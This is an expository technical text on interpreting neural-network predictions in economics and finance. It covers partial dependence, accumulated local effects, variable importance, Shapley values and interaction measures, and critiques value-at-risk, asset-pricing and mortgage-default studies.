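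Partial dependence and individual curves can both rely on predictions for implausible inputs. To compute the value at $x_1 = 0.3$, the researcher sets $x_1 = 0.3$ in every row, even where the other variables make that value implausible. If $x_1$ is floor area and $x_2$ is the number of rooms, some rows become eight-room flats of 30 square metres. The training data contain no such flats, so training does not constrain the network's predictions for them.

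One could instead average only over observations with $x_1$ near 0.3, which gives $E[f(X) \mid X_1 = x_1]$. Friedman preferred partial dependence because this conditional average also picks up the effects of other variables that move with $x_1$, as a linear regression coefficient does when those variables are left out.

Accumulated local effects try to escape both problems by averaging slopes rather than predictions. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, later published with Jingyu Zhu in 2020, defines

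$$ALE(x_1) = \int_{z_0}^{x_1} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X)\;\Big|\;X_1 = z\right]dz \;-\; \text{constant},$$

where $z_0$ is just below the smallest observed value and the constant makes the curve average to zero. In floor-area terms, the computation goes as follows:

1. Cut the range of floor area into intervals that hold equal numbers of homes.
2. For each home in the interval from 100 to 110 square metres, predict its price at 110 and at 100, leaving its other variables alone, and take the difference.
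3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the smallest interval upwards, and shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

The method changes each home's size by only a few square metres, so the model predicts prices only for homes close to real ones. Each difference is between two predictions for the same home, so the contribution of the number of rooms cancels if it simply adds to the price. With $n$ homes, the method takes $2n$ predictions however many intervals there are. Partial dependence takes $n$ for every grid point, which is 25 times as many with 50 points.

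Apley tested both curves on a neural network. The 200 observations lay along the line $x_2 = x_1$, with a little noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to each coordinate, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. He generated 50 such datasets and fitted a network with ten hidden units to each. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.965 to 0.975 against a theoretical 0.972. The accumulated curves were close to the true line and parabola every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Partial dependence can therefore be wrong even when the network fits very well, because it uses predictions in regions where the fit was never measured.

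It is less clear which curve is better when the variables interact. For $f = x_1x_2$, with both variables standard normal and correlation $\rho$, partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero everywhere and the accumulated curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$ (the 2016 version of the paper omits the factor of one half). Apley thinks neither is clearly more meaningful, and that one should not read a single-variable curve alone when the interaction is strong.

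### When two variables always move together

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every observation and spread evenly over $[0, 1]$. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ then give identical predictions for every observation, in the training sample and in any test sample of the same kind. Their curves for $x_1$ are as follows, with the accumulated curve starting from zero instead of centred:

| curve for $x_1$ | if the network learned $x_1^2$ | if it learned $x_1x_2$ |
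|---|---|---|
| profile at the means | $x_1^2$ | $0.5x_1$ |
| individual curves | $x_1^2$ for everyone | $x_{i,2}\,x_1$, a different line for each $i$ |
| partial dependence | $x_1^2$ | $0.5x_1$ |
| accumulated local effects | $x_1^2$ | $0.5x_1^2$ |
| conditional average | $x_1^2$ | $x_1^2$ |

At $x_1 = 1$, partial dependence is 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other, and a researcher cannot use any measure of fit to choose between them. The accumulated curve has the same two values there, even though it stays close to the data. It relies on the slope with respect to $x_1$ alone, and even a tiny step in $x_1$ alone leaves the diagonal.

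Nor are these the only two candidates. Every function of the form

$$f_c(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2 + c\,x_1(x_1-x_2)$$

fits equally well, because the last term is zero whenever $x_1 = x_2$. Setting $c=0$ gives $x_1x_2$ and $c=1$ gives $x_1^2$. Partial dependence and the accumulated curve both equal $(1+c)/2$ at $x_1=1$, and $c$ can be any number, so the answer can be any number too. At a point $(u,u)$ on the diagonal, the data determine only the sum of the two slopes, which is $2u$. How a network divides that sum between the variables depends on its architecture, penalties and random starting weights.

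Choosing a different curve cannot help, because every curve is computed from $f$ and the data don't determine $f$ off the diagonal. The conditional average is the same for every $c$ only because it attributes to $x_1$ the whole effect of both variables moving together. Data off the diagonal would help, and a small amount may be enough. If observations were scattered as in Apley's simulation, with outcome noise of 0.1, and only $c$ were unknown, least squares would estimate $c$ with a standard error of about 0.17, which easily separates 0 from 1. With a tenth of the scatter, the standard error would be 1.7, too large to distinguish them. A network has far more than one unknown, so it needs more data off the diagonal.

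Without such data, a researcher can add an assumption, for instance that theory excludes $x_2$ from the equation, or ask a question that can be answered from the data. If state and county unemployment are always equal in the data, the curve $f(v,v)$, which moves both together, is the same for every network that fits well. It is also the relevant curve for a recession that raises both.

### Importance is not sensitivity

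Papers often show a ranking of variables before any curves, with a bar for each variable's "importance". Several quantities go by that name. One is the loss increase from removal, in which the researcher drops variable $j$, retrains the model and records how much worse it predicts:

$$I_j^{\text{remove}} = E\big[(y-f_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] - E\big[(y-f(X))^2\big].$$

Permutation importance measures how much the loss rises, without retraining the model, when column $j$ is shuffled among the observations so that each borrower gets another borrower's credit score.

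Shapley values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They divide one prediction among the variables:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{u \not\ni j} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(u\cup\{j\}) - v(u)\big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables and $v(u)$ is the average prediction when the variables in the set $u$ take their values in $x$ and the rest vary as in the data. Informally, $\phi_j$ is the change in the prediction when variable $j$ is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the variables could be revealed. For each observation, the values $\phi_j$ sum to its prediction minus the average prediction. To rank variables, researchers usually average $|\phi_j|$ over the sample.

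The average absolute slope from the previous section makes another ranking. An invented linear example shows how far the four can disagree, even when the model has learned the true equation exactly:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 3x_4 + \varepsilon.$$

The inputs are normal with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 for the first three and 0.1 for $x_4$. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.95, and the other inputs are independent.

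| measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average absolute slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| rise in squared error, permuted | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| rise in squared error, removed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| average absolute Shapley value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

By slope, $x_4$ ranks first because a one-unit change in it changes the prediction the most, but it ranks last on the other measures because it hardly varies. By removal, $x_3$ ranks first because the model can replace $x_1$ with $x_2$ almost perfectly but has no substitute for $x_3$. Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. A policymaker considering a one-unit change in a variable cares about slopes, while a lender deciding whether to keep paying for a data series should look at removal. Sirignano and colleagues similarly distinguish a variable's explanatory power from the model's sensitivity to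 it in their mortgage study.

Friedman proposed a measure that combines slope and spread, $\sqrt{E[(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2]\cdot \mathrm{var}(x_j)}$. In the example it gives 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.3, which ranks the variables in the same order as permutation. It works less well for wiggly functions. With $x$ spread over $[0,1]$, $0.1\sin(100x)$ scores about 2, but changing $x$ never changes the prediction by more than 0.2.

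Correlated variables cause problems for importance measures as well as for curves. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that when two variables have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one moves many observations far outside the data, where predictions are unreliable. A common fix is to shuffle only among observations with similar values of the other variables. This avoids the extrapolation, but in a linear model the importance shrinks in proportion to $1-\rho^2$ and vanishes as the correlation $\rho$ approaches one. Zhu and Apley regard this as underestimating importance, which is fair if importance means what the model does with a variable. But the smaller value is right for the lender deciding which data to buy, because it measures the same thing as dropping the variable and refitting.

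Shapley values involve the same choice. Computing them requires a prediction for a borrower whose income is known but whose other variables are not. Filling in the others from the whole sample creates borrowers who could not exist. Filling them in from borrowers with similar incomes avoids this, but then variables the model doesn't use can get nonzero values. In Zhu and Apley's example, the model uses only $x_1$, with coefficient 1, and $x_2$ has correlation $\rho$ with $x_1$. The average squared Shapley values are $1-\tfrac{3}{4}\rho^2$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}\rho^2$ for $x_2$, or 0.32 and 0.23 when $\rho = 0.95$.

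The diagonal example shows the trade-off. At the point $(1,1)$, if omitted variables are filled in from the whole sample, the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2/3 and 0 for a network that learned $x_1^2$, and 1/3 each for one that learned $x_1x_2$. If omitted variables are filled in from similar observations, the values are 1/3 each for both networks. The second method is stable because it does not distinguish the two functions.

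Zhu and Apley propose a measure built from accumulated local slopes. It adds up each observation's small changes along paths that stay near the data, then takes the variance of the resulting curves. They report that it ranks variables much as permutation and Shapley values do when correlations are mild, does better when correlations are strong, and takes far less computation. It still uses slopes in one variable at a time, so it can't help on the diagonal either. They treat the fitted model as given and say that a poor model will produce misleading importances with any method.

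An experiment by Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, shows that a network that predicts poorly can also be a poor guide to which variables matter. Their networks classified cases into two groups using 784 inputs, of which only 64 were relevant. Those 64 had the same mean in both groups but were more spread out in one of them. With all the inputs, the network was wrong 49% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. The procedure then dropped the least important inputs in steps, retraining after each one, and the error fell to 0.5%. It kept only 23 of the 64 relevant inputs on average, along with about three irrelevant ones. Song and Li explain that the early networks predicted no better than chance, so their importance rankings were unreliable and the procedure dropped many relevant inputs.

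### Shapley values and derivatives in a value-at-risk study

*Forecasting Value-at-Risk Using Deep Neural Network Quantile Regression* (Chronopoulos, Raftapostolos and Kapetanios, 2023) compares Shapley values with partial derivatives on financial data. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, such as 1%. The networks therefore estimate a low quantile of returns instead of their average, using a loss function that penalises errors above and below the prediction unequally. The data are daily returns on the S&P 500 index from September 1985 to August 2020. Two of the four models have a single input, an estimate of current volatility. The third uses the previous day's value at risk and the size of the previous day's return, and the fourth splits that return into gains and losses.

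For every day in the sample, Chronopoulos and colleagues computed the network's derivative with respect to each input and an approximate Shapley value, and plotted them next to the constant coefficient of a linear quantile regression. The derivatives fluctuated around the linear coefficient and jumped during the crises of 1987, 2008 and March 2020, most of all in 1987. The Shapley values followed a similar pattern but varied more. In the models with several inputs, the previous day's value at risk mattered most, losses mattered somewhat and gains hardly at all. Chronopoulos and colleagues conclude that derivatives are more stable, easier to interpret and much faster to compute than Shapley values.

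The finding about stability is weaker than it looks, because the two measures would behave differently even for a straight line. If $f(x) = \beta x$, the derivative is $\beta$ every day, while the Shapley value of the only input is $\beta(x_t - \bar{x})$, which rises and falls with volatility itself. With one input, the Shapley value is just the prediction minus a baseline, so it should move a lot when the prediction does. The two series also have different units, which makes it hard to say which is more volatile.

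One can also read the crisis spikes more simply. In a one-input model, the derivative depends only on that day's volatility, so a jump in 2008 means that the fitted curve is steeper at high volatility. A plot of the prediction against volatility would show this directly. Few days are as extreme as those of October 1987, so the data give the least information about the slope where it is largest.

Derivatives are faster to compute than Shapley values, but this matters little for these models, which have only three inputs. Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every subset of the inputs, and three inputs have only eight subsets. The 49 stock characteristics that Dixon and Polson used have about 560 trillion subsets, so their Shapley values have to be approximated, whereas a single backward pass still gives all 49 derivatives. However, derivatives describe small changes, so they can't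 account for how a forecast got from its usual level to its level in a crash. A risk manager who has to explain that to a board needs something like a Shapley value.

### Rankings and curves for US stock returns

Many later papers in finance take their variable rankings from Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020). *Neural Networks and Value at Risk* (2020) called it "already legendary". Gu and colleagues compared linear models, trees and neural networks at predicting the returns of individual US stocks. Trees and networks did best, which they attributed to interactions between predictors that the other methods miss. Adding hidden layers helped only up to three, and deeper networks did worse.

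They measured a variable's importance by setting it to zero for every stock, without refitting the model, and recording the fall in $R^2$. Their characteristics were monthly ranks from −1 to 1, so zero meant the median firm. This measure is close to permutation, except that every firm gets the median value instead of another firm's value. It has the same weakness when variables are correlated. Many of their predictors are closely related, such as returns over the past six months and over the past twelve, and setting one to the median for a stock that ranks at the top on the other creates a firm that rarely exists. For the curves, they moved one characteristic from −1 to 1 and held all the others at their medians. This is the profile, the simplest of the four curves.

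All the methods ranked versions of momentum (recent returns), liquidity (how easily a stock trades) and volatility as the leading predictors. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But all the methods used the same data, with the same correlations, and the same measure of importance, so their rankings could share the same errors.

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) applied the approach to a different kind of model and rescaled the importance of its top twenty variables to sum to one. Such shares are easy to compare across models, but they don't show how little of the variation in returns a model may explain. If a model explains 0.4% of the variation in monthly returns, a variable with a quarter of the total importance accounts for 0.1%.

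Researchers have recently asked whether $R^2$ is the right measure for investors. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) treats the attribution of portfolio performance to individual variables as a separate line of research from the older one on explaining predictions. In *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, Jo and Kim (2026) examined which characteristics add economic value to machine-learning portfolios, using data the models had not seen. They found that microcaps, the very smallest listed companies, distort the results, and that some predictors lower returns. Signals of liquidity and risk mattered most, so two of the 2020 paper's three groups remain near the top. Because microcaps are numerous, they have a large weight in an $R^2$ that counts every stock equally. But large investors can hardly buy them, so a variable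 that mainly predicts microcap returns can rank high and still earn these investors very little.

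## Interactions between variables

Two variables interact when the output's sensitivity to one depends on the value of the other. For example, the unemployment rate may matter a great deal for borrowers with poor credit and hardly at all for others. Interactions appear in sensitivity plots as individual curves that are not parallel, but inspecting these plots is impractical with hundreds of variables. Second derivatives measure interactions more directly.

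### Cross-partial derivatives

Two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in a smooth function $f$ if the cross-partial derivative $\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}$ is nonzero somewhere. This derivative measures how fast the slope on $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ rises, and swapping the two variables gives the same number. If $f = x_1x_2$, it equals 1 everywhere. If $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, it is zero, although both slopes vary, because each slope depends only on its own variable.

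The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, with each variable's own curvature on the diagonal and the interactions off it. For a network with one hidden layer, the entries are

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \sum_u w_u\,\sigma''(z_u)\,W_{ui}W_{uj},$$

where $W_{ui}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $u$, $z_u$ is the unit's weighted sum and $w_u$ is the weight leaving it. A unit contributes to an interaction only if both variables enter it and its activation function is curved at that point. In a deeper network, each hidden layer adds a term of the same kind:

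$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big(J^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h^{(\ell)}}\circ\sigma''\big(z^{(\ell)}\big)\right)J^{(\ell)}, \qquad J^{(\ell)} = \frac{\partial z^{(\ell)}}{\partial x}.$$

Software computes the cross-partial by differentiating the gradient a second time, which takes about one more pass per variable. If the researcher standardised the inputs, dividing the cross-partial by both standard deviations converts it back to the original units.

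The small network from earlier shows the arithmetic:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1) + 2\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose we replace each ReLU with a softplus. At $(1, 0.5)$ both weighted sums equal 0.5, where the second derivative of softplus is 0.235. The cross-partial is $1(0.235)(1)(1) + 2(0.235)(1)(-1) = -0.235$, so a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the slope on $x_1$.

### Mixed differences for ReLU networks

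With the original ReLU units, $\sigma''$ is zero except at the kinks, so the whole Hessian is zero almost everywhere if the output layer is linear. Yet this network has an interaction. Its slope on $x_1$ is 3 at $(1, 0.5)$ and 1 at $(0.5, 0.8)$. The slopes change only at the kinks, where the second derivative does not exist.

A mixed difference gets around this by comparing four predictions:

$$\Delta_{12} = f(x_1+d,\,x_2+d) - f(x_1+d,\,x_2) - f(x_1,\,x_2+d) + f(x_1,\,x_2).$$

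From $(0,0)$ with $d=1$, the mixed difference equals $1 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -1$. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the prediction when $x_2 = 0$, but only 1 when $x_2 = 1$. For a smooth function, the mixed difference is the integral of the cross-partial over the square with the four points as corners. For a ReLU network, it comes entirely from the kinks that cross the square, and here the first unit contributes +1 and the second −2.

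The four-point difference depends on the step size. From $(1, 0.5)$, a step of 0.1 gives zero because it crosses no kink, and a step of 1 gives −1. Dividing by $d^2$ approximates the cross-partial of a smooth function when the step is small, but at a kink the ratio grows in magnitude as the step shrinks. From $(0,0)$, it is −1 for a step of 1, −20 for a step of 0.1 and −200 for a step of 0.01. It is better to choose a meaningful step, such as two percentage points of unemployment, and report it with the undivided difference. For two dummy variables the step is 1. All four points must also be plausible cases, which is harder to ensure than for a slope.

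When cross-partials are averaged over the data, positive and negative values can cancel, as they can for slopes. In Dixon and Polson's benchmark, the only interaction comes from the term $10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$, whose cross-partial is about 31 at $(0,0)$ and −31 at $(1,1)$. Since the inputs are uniform, the average cross-partial equals the mixed difference over the whole unit square, which is $10\sin\pi - 0 - 0 + 0 = 0$, so a ranking by signed averages would miss this interaction. This matters in finance, where, as Dixon and colleagues note, researchers have used fitted networks to rank interactions as well as single predictors.

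### Probabilities and log-odds

Whether two variables interact can depend on the scale of the outcome. The default rates below are invented.

| | 5% unemployment | 9% unemployment | change | ratio of probabilities | ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low credit score | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| high credit score | 2% | 4.4% | 2.4 points | 2.2 | 2.25 |

In percentage points, unemployment matters much more for borrowers with low scores, but in proportional terms it matters slightly more for those with high scores. There is no interaction in log-odds, so a logit without a product term would fit these four numbers perfectly.

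A logit with a product term $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$ in its index, the linear sum inside the S-curve, has the cross-partial

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\partial x_2} = \beta_{12}\,p(1-p) + (\beta_1+\beta_{12}x_2)(\beta_2+\beta_{12}x_1)\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

If $\beta_{12} = 0$, only the second part remains, which equals $\beta_1\beta_2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$. In the default logit from the first section, unemployment has a coefficient of 0.4. If we add credit score with a coefficient of −1 per 100 points, the cross-partial is −0.017 for a borrower with a default probability of 0.05, zero at 0.5 and +0.038 at 0.8. Its sign depends on the borrower's default probability even though the index contains no interaction.

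In *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, Ai and Norton (2003) showed economists that the interaction effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to the coefficient on the product term, and that standard software did not calculate the effect's significance. They found 72 articles in 13 economics journals from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models. According to Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, none interpreted the coefficient correctly. Their software calculates the interaction effect for every observation and plots it against the predicted probability, which is also a sensible plot for a neural network. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, extend the results to logged outcomes, ordered outcomes and panel data.

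The coefficient $\beta_{12}$ is still useful because its exponential, the ratio of two odds ratios, shows whether unemployment multiplies the odds of default by the same factor in both groups. This may matter to a researcher who thinks the index is meaningful in itself, for example as a utility. A bank estimating how many borrowers will default needs the probabilities. Reporting an interaction in the odds as an interaction in the probabilities, or the reverse, is misleading.

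The same choice arises with a network, and ReLU units add a trap. Let $V$ be the log-odds that a ReLU network computes before the final S-curve, and let subscripts denote derivatives. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\partial x_2} = p(1-p)\,V_{12} + p(1-p)(1-2p)\,V_1V_2.$$

Automatic differentiation sets $V_{12}$ to zero, so it returns only the second term, which has the same form as in a plain logit. The result is nonzero and looks reasonable, but it omits every interaction the hidden layers have learned. Mixed differences of $V$ or of $p$ include these interactions.

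### Measuring interactions over a whole dataset

In 2008 Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the H-statistic, which needs no derivatives. It compares the joint partial dependence of two variables with the sum of their separate partial dependence curves, after shifting each to average zero over the data:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}.$$

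If the two variables do not interact, the bracket is zero for every observation. For $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with independent standard normal inputs, the separate curves are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the bracket is $x_1x_2$ and $H^2 = 1/3$. To show whether a variable interacts with any of the others, a similar statistic compares the full prediction with the sum of that variable's curve and the joint function of all the others. For three variables, the bracket is their joint function minus the three pairwise functions plus the three single-variable curves.

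$H$ is a ratio, so a negligible interaction can have a high value. The function $x_3 + 0.01x_1x_2$ has $H_{12} = 1$, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has an effect on its own. The square root of the average squared bracket, 0.01 here, is a better measure of the interaction's size. The calculation is also slow. With 1,000 observations, each pair needs a million predictions, and 272 variables form 36,856 pairs.

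Correlated inputs are a more serious difficulty. In the example from the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every observation, so every function of the form $x_1x_2 + c\,x_1(x_1-x_2)$ fits the data equally well. The cross-partial of these functions is $1-c$, and $H$ is $|1-c|/4$. A network that learned $x_1x_2$ has $H = 0.25$, and one that learned $x_1^2$ has $H = 0$. $H$ can also exceed 1, since $c = 10$ gives $H = 2.25$.

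Other methods use the network's derivatives directly. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020) define an interaction among any number of variables as the cross-partial derivative with respect to all of them. For regression, their procedure, Taylor-based neural interaction detection, replaces the ReLU with the GELU, a similar but smooth activation function, so that the higher derivatives exist. For classification, it relies on the softmax to make the network differentiable, which has the problem described above if the hidden units are still ReLUs.

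To save computing time, the method averages the cross-partials over only four observations, the three closest to the mean, minimum and mode of the data and one drawn at random. Since three variables can interact only if every pair among them does, it also searches one order at a time, keeping the ten strongest combinations at each order before moving to the next.

Lerman and colleagues tested Taylor-based detection on ten invented functions with known interactions. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, so guessing gives 0.5. For pairs, Taylor-based detection averaged 0.975, compared with 0.92 for an earlier method that reads interactions from the network's weights and 0.764 for RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's rule-based model. For three-way interactions, Taylor-based detection scored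 0.76 and the weight-based method scored 0.08, but these scores cover only combinations that at least one of the two methods had found.

These are good results for derivatives, but the shortcuts together can miss an interaction. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs centred on zero, the cross-partial of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_3$, which is close to zero for an observation near the mean. If most of the four observations are near the mean, the procedure may discard the pairs and never test the three-way interaction, even though its cross-partial is 1 everywhere. Averaging squared cross-partials over a few hundred observations would be safer, and it is computationally feasible for pairs.

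### The mortgage network

Sirignano and colleagues applied these ideas to about 70% of the mortgages issued in the United States from 1995 to 2014. Each observation is one month of one loan, and there are about 3.5 billion observations. The outcome is which of seven states the loan is in the following month: up to date, 30 days late, 60 days late, at least 90 days late, in foreclosure, owned by the lender after a failed auction, or paid off. Of the 272 inputs, 234 describe the loan and its payment history, 25 mark missing values, and 13 describe the economy, such as local unemployment and house prices. The network has five layers, with ReLU units and a softmax output. They trained it on data up to April 2012, chose its settings using the next six months, and tested it on November 2012 to May 2014.

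On the test data, a multinomial logit had a loss of 0.1805, where the loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to what happened. A neural network with one hidden layer reduced the loss to 0.1685, one with five layers to 0.1670, and an average of eight five-layer networks to 0.1654. In 50 pools of 10,000 loans, the logit predicted an average of 2,854 early repayments per pool over a year and the network predicted 1,457, compared with 1,724 that occurred.

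Sirignano and colleagues regard the gain from depth as strong evidence of complex nonlinearities, and the logit certainly misses something. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from interactions. A model that adds up one flexible curve per variable would also beat the logit. They did not fit one, but comparing it with the network would have measured the value of interactions directly.

### Unemployment comes first in one ranking and 17th in another

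In their 2018 working paper, Sirignano and colleagues ranked variables by explanatory power and by sensitivity. To measure explanatory power, they set one variable at a time to zero for every loan in the test data, without refitting the network, and recorded its loss. The loss with all variables in place is 0.167. To measure sensitivity, they averaged the absolute slope over the data for one transition at a time. The slopes below are per standard deviation, with ranks in brackets.

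| variable | loss when set to zero | slope, early repayment | slope, becoming 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| state unemployment | 1.160 (1st) | 0.021 (17th) | 0.006 (21st) |
| current balance | 0.303 (2nd) | 0.188 (1st) | 0.032 (4th) |
| original interest rate | 0.233 (3rd) | 0.050 (3rd) | 0.024 (6th) |
| credit score | 0.204 (4th) | 0.029 (13th) | 0.045 (2nd) |
| times 30 days late in past year | 0.179 (5th) | 0.038 (7th) | 0.065 (1st) |

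They explain the disagreement by noting that a slope concerns small changes and a single transition, while the loss covers all transitions together. That is true, but the loss of 1.160 is suspiciously large. It means the typical probability the network gave to the actual outcome fell from about 85% to 31%. Predicting the average monthly frequencies alone would give a loss of about 0.17 on loans that are up to date, which are the great majority.

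A network refitted without state unemployment could hardly do as badly as 1.160, since it could rely on county unemployment or simply on those frequencies. The inputs were standardised, so zero stands for average unemployment, which should not be an extreme value. The figure is also hard to reconcile with slopes of 0.021 and 0.006 per standard deviation. It may show how this network behaves when state unemployment contradicts its other inputs, but it is weak evidence for the working paper's main claim that unemployment explains more than any other variable. The 2021 journal version omits this ranking.

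Current balance may rank first by slope because early repayment is much more likely on loans that are almost paid off. The fitted probability of early repayment falls from over 60% a month for the smallest balances to about 10% at \$8,000, and is nearly flat above \$15,000. If the standard deviation of balances is around \$150,000, the slope below \$8,000 is about 9 per standard deviation, and about 2% of all loans falling in that range would be enough to produce the average of 0.188. The ranking would then mainly reflect people making the last few payments on a loan, and most borrowers' repayment would barely depend on their balance.

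Sirignano and colleagues also compare the network's average slopes with the logit's and conclude that the logit misrepresents the true sensitivities. The average slope for the original interest rate is 0.050 in the network and 0.160 in the logit, and for current balance it is 0.188 in the network and 0.036 in the logit. Their conclusion is plausible for the balance, given how curved the relationship is, but the comparison means little for interest rates. The inputs include the current rate minus the national rate, the original rate minus the national rate, and the current rate minus the original rate. The third is exactly the first minus the second, so the data cannot determine how either model should divide the slope among them.

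### Unemployment and credit scores

The best-known finding is that a rise in unemployment from 7% to 11% reduces early repayment mainly among borrowers with low credit scores. The scores compared are 630 and 730, the medians for subprime and prime loans. Early repayment is equally sensitive to unemployment at both scores when unemployment is between 5% and 7%, and the sensitivities converge again above 11%. An investor who hedges mortgages against unemployment using one fixed sensitivity would therefore hedge some loans too much and others too little.

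This interaction must be present in the log-odds as well as in the probabilities. Borrowers with the higher score repay early more often at every level of unemployment. With probabilities this low, a logit without a product term would also give them the steeper curve, but the network gives them the flatter one.

Several of the study's other interactions may only reflect the shape of the logistic function. Above a credit score of 800, the fitted probability of falling behind hardly depends on the interest rate, while below 650 it depends on it strongly. A plain logit would produce much the same pattern, because its slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is nearly fifty times larger at a probability of 5% than at 0.1%. Similarly, Sirignano and colleagues report that early repayment becomes insensitive to interest rates when unemployment is high, but the fitted probability there is close to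 zero and so cannot vary much.

The same ambiguity applies to the gap in late payment between high- and low-unemployment states, which closes as house prices rise. If high unemployment always doubled the probability of late payment, rates of 4% and 2% could fall to 0.2% and 0.1% as prices rose, and the gap would seem to vanish on a plot. Plotting the log-odds would resolve the ambiguity in all three cases.

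### Ranking pairs and triplets

To rank interactions, Sirignano and colleagues define the strength of a pair in the 2018 working paper as the average of

$$\left|\sum_{i,j=1}^{2}\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right| = \left|h_{11} + 2h_{12} + h_{22}\right|,$$

where $h$ is the fitted probability of a transition and subscripts again denote derivatives. The sum includes each variable's own second derivative, so it measures how the prediction curves when both variables rise together. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ it equals 4, although there is no interaction. For $-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ it equals 0, although the cross-partial is 1.

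The journal version repeats this expression, but its appendix also gives the formula for ReLU networks, which is the average absolute mixed difference, a proper measure of interaction. Sirignano and colleagues state that multiplying it by $2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the step, estimates the expression above. For a smooth function and a small step, however, the result approaches $2|h_{12}|$, without the other two terms. The sum should probably have covered only $i \neq j$, which gives exactly this limit.

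The published rankings are therefore sound if the code followed the appendix. These are the strongest pairs, with the average absolute values that they report in thousandths:

| early repayment | value | becoming 30 days late | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| original rate, state unemployment | 1.33 | credit score, loan term | 1.68 |
| original rate, months up to date in past year | 1.21 | original rate, loan term | 1.28 |
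| original rate, loan term | 0.87 | months up to date in past year, loan term | 1.27 |
| credit score, original rate | 0.86 | state unemployment, loan term | 0.91 |

Current balance is absent from the top six pairs for early repayment, although its curve bends more sharply than any other the paper describes. This suggests that its curvature did not affect the ranking. The paper does not give the step size, so the interaction values cannot be converted into changes in a slope. For late payment, the pairs ranked fifth and sixth each combine loan term with an indicator for a missing value. Interactions like these may have more to do with how loan servicers fill in their records than with borrowers.

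The formula for triplets has a different fault. A proper three-way difference, with the prediction written $h_{+++}$ when all three variables have shifted and $h_{000}$ when none has, is

$$h_{+++} - h_{++0} - h_{+0+} - h_{0++} + h_{+00} + h_{0+0} + h_{00+} - h_{000}.$$

The printed equation for three-way interactions omits the terms that shift one variable at a time. For a linear model, it gives minus the sum of the three slopes times the step, when the result should be zero. With small steps, the ranking would mostly reflect the variables' slopes, so current balance should dominate the list. Yet current balance appears in only one of the six strongest triplets for early repayment, and the list begins with original rate, credit score and state unemployment. The calculation therefore probably included the missing terms, and the error is only in the printed equation.

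### Do the curves leave the data?

The mortgage curves are profiles, with every other variable held at its average. The steep part of the curve for current balance therefore describes a loan of average original size and average age on which the borrower owes only a few thousand dollars. A 30-year loan of \$186,000, the average size, at 6% interest still has about \$173,000 outstanding after five years, and the balance reaches \$8,000 only when about seven payments remain. The data span less than 20 years. Real loans with such balances are mostly smaller, shorter or older, or their borrowers have paid ahead of schedule, so very few real loans match the steepest part of the curve.

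The curves for the two credit scores have a milder version of this problem. Both borrowers have the average interest rate of about 6%. The median for subprime loans is 7.8%, and three-quarters of them have a rate of at least 6.3%, so the borrower with a score of 630 has an unusually low rate for a subprime loan. State unemployment also varies while county unemployment is held at its average, so at 11% or more the curves describe counties with average unemployment in a state that is in a recession.

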